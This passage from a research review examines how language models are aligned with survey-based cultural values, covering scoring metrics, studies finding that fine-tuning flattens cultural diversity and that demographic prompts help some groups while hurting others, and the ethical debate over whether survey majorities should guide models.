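Countries in the survey can have missing data too. Interviewers did not ask Egyptians about homosexuality, sex before marriage, prostitution or casual sex, and they did not ask Iranians about prostitution or casual sex. These are among the questions on which countries differ most. A persona panel for Egypt has no Egyptian data on them, and a test of any method on Egypt has to leave them out. This may partly explain why the ten models matched Egyptians poorly, because the missing questions include some on which the models did best elsewhere. Hofstede's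 published scores are even less specific, since they treat the Arab countries as one unit.

A developer can name a country in the prompt or train a model on its own answers without survey records, but can't check the result when those records are missing, as is the case for Senegal. Borrowing data from neighboring countries did better than the models in the European test of simulated respondents, but it works only where the neighbors have records, and none of Senegal's neighbors took part in the seventh wave.

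## Who is left out when a country is given one set of values?

Suppose 55 percent of a country's people agree with a statement and 45 percent disagree. A model that always answers "agree" matches the majority answer and gets a perfect cultural alignment score of 100, but it misrepresents 45 percent of the people. It would get the same score in a country where 95 percent agreed.

### Majority answers and full distributions

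Durmus and colleagues instead score a model against the whole distribution of answers, so a perfect match here means giving "agree" a probability of 55 percent. The two targets can rank models in opposite orders. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 48 percent misses the majority answer, because its likelier answer is "disagree". But only 7 percentage points of its probability are misplaced, compared with 45 for the model that always agrees. Luo and colleagues saw a similar conflict: training Llama 3.1 on each group's most common answer made it match the groups' full distributions less well.

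Scoring a model against individual respondents also favors the majority answer. If 55 percent of respondents agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement is right for 55 percent of them. A model that predicts agreement at random 55 percent of the time matches the distribution but is right for only 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 percent, of them. Unless a model can tell who disagrees, training it to predict individuals' answers pushes it toward the majority answer.

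A model can match a country's overall distribution of answers exactly and still be wrong about groups within it. In a country with equal numbers of women and men, if 70 percent of women and 40 percent of men agree with a statement, the national figure is 55 percent. A model that swaps the figures for women and men also gets 55 percent.

### Does training flatten differences between cultures?

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested whether training a model on survey answers makes its answers for different cultures more alike. They fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, using 20 respondents per country. They also trained a second version of each model without the data from the United States and Australia. The models then answered 31 questions as 80 other respondents from each country, using prompts that gave details such as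 age, sex, education and social class.

For both alignment and diversity, the researchers measured similarity with much the same soft score as AlKhamissi and colleagues, which gives partial credit for near misses. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and that of the person it is playing. Diversity compares the model's answers for people from different countries:

diversity = average of (1 − similarity between the answers for two people from different countries)

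Both scores run from 0 to 100. Real people have a diversity score of 37.9. The table also shows how often each model gave the most common human answer.

| Model | Diversity before training | Diversity after training | Diversity after training without the US and Australia | Most common answer, before | Most common answer, after training on all countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
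| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 40.2% | 54.8% |

Training raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while diversity fell below 11. Gemma 2's diversity score of 0.5 means it gave almost the same answers for a Nigerian as for a New Zealander.

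The human score of 37.9 is hard for a model to match because it includes disagreement within countries. Two people from different countries can disagree for the same reasons two neighbors do, so a model that gave every country its own typical answer would still score lower than people do. A high score isn't necessarily good, since random answers would also be diverse. Some of the diversity the models lost may have been noise.

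Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models settling on the majority answer. Their figures support this only in part. People in the survey gave an average of 3.61 different answers to each question, but after training, Gemma 2 gave only 1.07, so it answered most questions the same way for everyone. Yet its answers matched the most common human answer less than half the time.

On a question about how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a safe compromise because it lies close to several popular options. But an option that more than half of people choose always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers, so "trust somewhat" would have scored better.

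They also describe one Nigerian persona for which training lowered alignment in every model family, in one case from 51.5 to 37.6. A single persona is weak evidence about minorities in general, but it shows that a rising average can hide a large loss for some people.

The models in this study learned from only 280 respondents, so more data might preserve more of the differences. But Agarwal and colleagues found a similar loss with much more data. Their survey-based comparisons kept most of the differences between countries. From these comparisons, a simple program could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent using the original survey answers. But models trained on the comparisons with DPO kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data kept 30 percent,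 so the training method matters as well as the data.

### Do models overstate agreement within a country?

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, estimates how far the members of a group share one set of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to World Values Survey respondents in ten countries and to ten language models. For each country and topic, they took these steps:

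1. Correlate each respondent's answers with every other respondent's.
2. Find the single pattern that explains the most variation in these correlations, and calculate the share it explains. A larger share means stronger agreement.
3. Estimate the group's consensus answer to each question, giving more weight to respondents who follow the pattern closely.
4. Do the same for the models, using each model's answers to six prompts about the country.

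They then compared the consensus answers and calculated

excess agreement = share explained among the models − share explained among people

The table shows six of the 12 topics. A positive number means the models agreed with one another more than people did. Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States have high ethnic diversity and count as multi-culture. The single-culture countries are Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

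| Topic | Same consensus answer, multi-culture | Same consensus answer, single-culture | Excess agreement, multi-culture | Excess agreement, single-culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | 0.228 | 0.121 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | 0.139 | 0.082 |
| Ethical values | 34% | 50% | −0.101 | −0.216 |
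| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.031 | −0.305 |

The models overstated agreement on 10 of the 12 topics in multi-culture countries and on 8 in single-culture ones. On religion and corruption, they mostly found people's consensus answer but overstated how many people shared it. On science and economics, they agreed strongly with one another on answers that usually differed from people's. On ethics and happiness, people agreed with one another more than the models did.

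Averaged over all 12 topics, the excess was 0.09 in multi-culture countries and 0.01 in single-culture ones. This fits the worry that models simplify diverse countries most, but the evidence is weak. Each group had five countries, and the difference was statistically significant only for happiness, where the models understated agreement in both groups.

It's also unclear how much the models should agree. The ten models were answering prompts about a country, and no one can expect them to disagree the way a thousand citizens do. If several models estimate a country's typical answer, they ought to agree. Their agreement becomes a problem when a researcher treats their answers as a sample of the population.

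Outsiders may also overestimate how much people in a country agree about its norms. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people disagreed most when they judged everyday situations from their own country, perhaps because familiarity makes norms seem more negotiable. Models could match the majority's choice in such situations without reflecting how much people disagreed.

### Whom do demographic prompts help?

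A model's default answers fit some people within a country better than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models were closer to people with more education and income, and further from religious people. They matched Muslims less well than any other social group in the study.

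One possible remedy is to name a person's social group in the prompt. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate English texts were on a five-point scale. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with the ratings of people from the named group, using

s = 1 − (1/4) Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

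Here Pₖ is the model's total probability for ratings up to point k, Qₖ is the share of the group's ratings up to that point, and the sum runs over the first four points. A perfect match gives 1.

One example shows why the similarity measure doesn't compare averages. Four men and four women rated a comment about politicians controlling women's bodies. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two the middle one. Two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, but the women were far more divided. The shares of men and women who chose a given rating or lower differ by 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25 across the four lowest ratings. These differences average 0.25, so the similarity is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75.

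When the prompt named no group, the models generally matched White and college-educated people best. Naming a group barely changed the average score of instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, but scores rose for White people and men and fell for Black people, Asian people and women. The match with Black people fell by 0.033 overall.

Most of the harm was in the offensiveness ratings, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black people, by 0.035 for Asian people and for women, and by 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 equals moving about 30 percent of the model's probability one step further from the group's ratings. No minority profile did worse on politeness. The results also don't divide perfectly between majority and minority groups, because people with only a high school education gained while those with graduate degrees lost.

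Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the losses partly to stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black people's offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, but naming Black people raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but naming women raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

Accuracy also changed because naming almost any group made the models rate texts as more offensive and more polite. This made their offensiveness ratings, which were already too high, less accurate. It improved their politeness ratings, which had been too low, even when the increase had nothing to do with how the group differed from other people.

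Models without instruction tuning didn't show this split. Naming a group helped 10 of the 11 such models tested, and every group gained on average. Instruction tuning therefore seems to cause much of the unevenness, although the tuned models were more accurate to begin with. Larger models did not respond better to the prompts than smaller ones.

### Can a panel preserve disagreement?

Calibrated value personas, the method by Abels and colleagues, can preserve disagreement. The panel can include personas based on people who disagree with the majority, and the calibration step gives less popular answers more weight.

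For example, suppose a panel assigns probabilities of 2, 8, 70 and 20 percent to the four points of a scale, for an average answer of 3.08. Raising the temperature to 2 spreads the probability more evenly but lowers the average to 2.93. The calibration then shifts some probability toward the higher options until the average returns to 3.08, which gives 5.4, 13.4, 48.9 and 32.3 percent. The two lowest options together rise from 10 to about 19 percent, so the minority view is more visible.

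Even without calibration, value personas made answers more varied than naming the country did. They also narrowed the accuracy gap between Britain and countries that models usually represent poorly.

The calibration adds a realistic amount of disagreement but uses no information about who disagrees, so it could give the right national distribution while attributing the minority view to the wrong people. Abels and colleagues caution that better predictions for a population don't imply accurate predictions for individuals.

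A panel can include different views and still produce a single answer that overrides some of them. Dao-Sy and colleagues checked how often this happened with DISCA, which combines four personas, one for each of three age groups and one for the whole population. Only two models had complete records. By the method's internal measure, at least one persona was worse off in 51.4 percent of the dilemmas on one model and 53.3 percent on the other.

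The personas are prompts, and none represents an ethnic or religious minority, so these losses don't mean that DISCA harmed half of a country's people. Some losses are also unavoidable, because when the default answer lies between two personas' preferences, moving toward one means moving away from the other. The four personas split on only about one dilemma in ten, so many of the losses were probably small. But the method's extra penalty for moving away from a persona doesn't guarantee that the persona is protected.

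Averaging people's preferences can disadvantage a minority even when everyone counts equally. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyzed a population of two groups that weigh the features of a dilemma differently. When these weights are averaged, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population.

Suppose each group's weights form an arrow of the same length, the minority is 30 percent of the population, and the two arrows are at right angles. The averaged arrow lies 23 degrees from the majority's and 67 from the minority's. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins 23/90, or about 26 percent, of the disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, it wins only about 13 percent. The minority can do even worse if both groups misreport their preferences to get their way. Feffer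 and colleagues show that any stable outcome in which each group sticks to one strategy then gives the majority every disputed case.

### Should a survey majority guide a model?

Matching a survey more closely improves a model only if the model ought to reflect what the survey found. Those who favor adapting models to local values point out that the default is not neutral. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that aligning models with "human" values often means aligning them with Western ones in practice.

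In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues more broadly that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live, so building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. In his view, aligning AI with the principles of justice that a society endorses would largely avoid this. Such principles are more than a list of majority opinions, however. A society can endorse religious freedom even if most of its members disapprove of a particular religion.

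OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* also supports adaptation. It says that AI should respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values, and that governments want this. But a government may not speak for its people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* cites a report by the news site Semafor on a custom ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. One source said the country wants the chatbot to follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

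Gabriel also sets limits on local control. Wide support doesn't always make a practice acceptable, unless one accepts a naive form of cultural relativism, and AI may need constraints against oppressive practices that most people in a society favor. Gabriel sees human rights as a promising basis for them, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer reasons to support human rights. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) also defends human rights as a basis, while acknowledging the objection that they are not truly universal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights paramount.

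Human rights leave many questions open. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance on what to do beyond avoiding harm. Rights to goods and services, which give more guidance, have less support. Neither kind settles how much weight a model should give to parents' wishes when someone asks for career advice.

The conflict is sharper when a majority wants to restrict other people's rights. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately did not filter their data, so if a respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, the training examples defend that view. They leave others to decide how models should handle such values. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) takes the firmer position that cultural alignment should not entrench harmful bias in the name of representing people, and warns that national averages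 can obscure minority views within a country.

Researchers also disagree about what a model may assume about an individual. Dao-Sy and colleagues say that a system should never infer someone's values from their nationality and should use the person's stated preferences where possible. Agarwal and colleagues warn that assuming users hold their country's average values can stereotype them, but that ignoring national tendencies can erase real cultural differences.

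Wightman and colleagues describe a disagreement among social scientists about how much nationality reveals about a person's values. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units. In Wightman and colleagues' data, country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in how well models matched individual people. Fifteen social characteristics together explained about as much or less. Country still left most of the variation unexplained, so it is useful for estimating a population's values but a poor substitute for asking an individual.

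The most basic objection is that a survey of what people think doesn't establish what a model ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call inferring the second from the first a naturalistic fallacy. They also reject adding a premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values, because whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. They apply the same argument to the Moral Machine. If a culture values members of an ethnic minority less, a car that copied its preferences would too. Designers can avoid this by leaving ethnicity out of the dilemmas, but that is their own ethical choice, and the results no longer represent the culture accurately.

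Researchers who use surveys often make modest claims for them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) defends the World Values Survey as a description of people's values, separate from the question of which values are right. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) takes no position on whether models should match survey answers and calls for communities to deliberate about it. The objection that one set of values leaves people out has little force against a model that only reports what Jordanians think about divorce, but much more against one that uses the same figures to advise a Jordanian whether to get divorced.

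But the objection doesn't favor the default, since a model's training text and feedback are also only facts about what some people wrote and preferred. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that designers can respect several conceptions of a good life without accepting every value, but can't avoid a moral choice where values directly conflict. Kim and colleagues would still give observation a role in that choice. On their account, ethical principles set the conditions an action must meet, and evidence about people's values and beliefs helps show whether it meets them. For example, a principle of respecting autonomy makes it important to find out what the person asking for advice wants.
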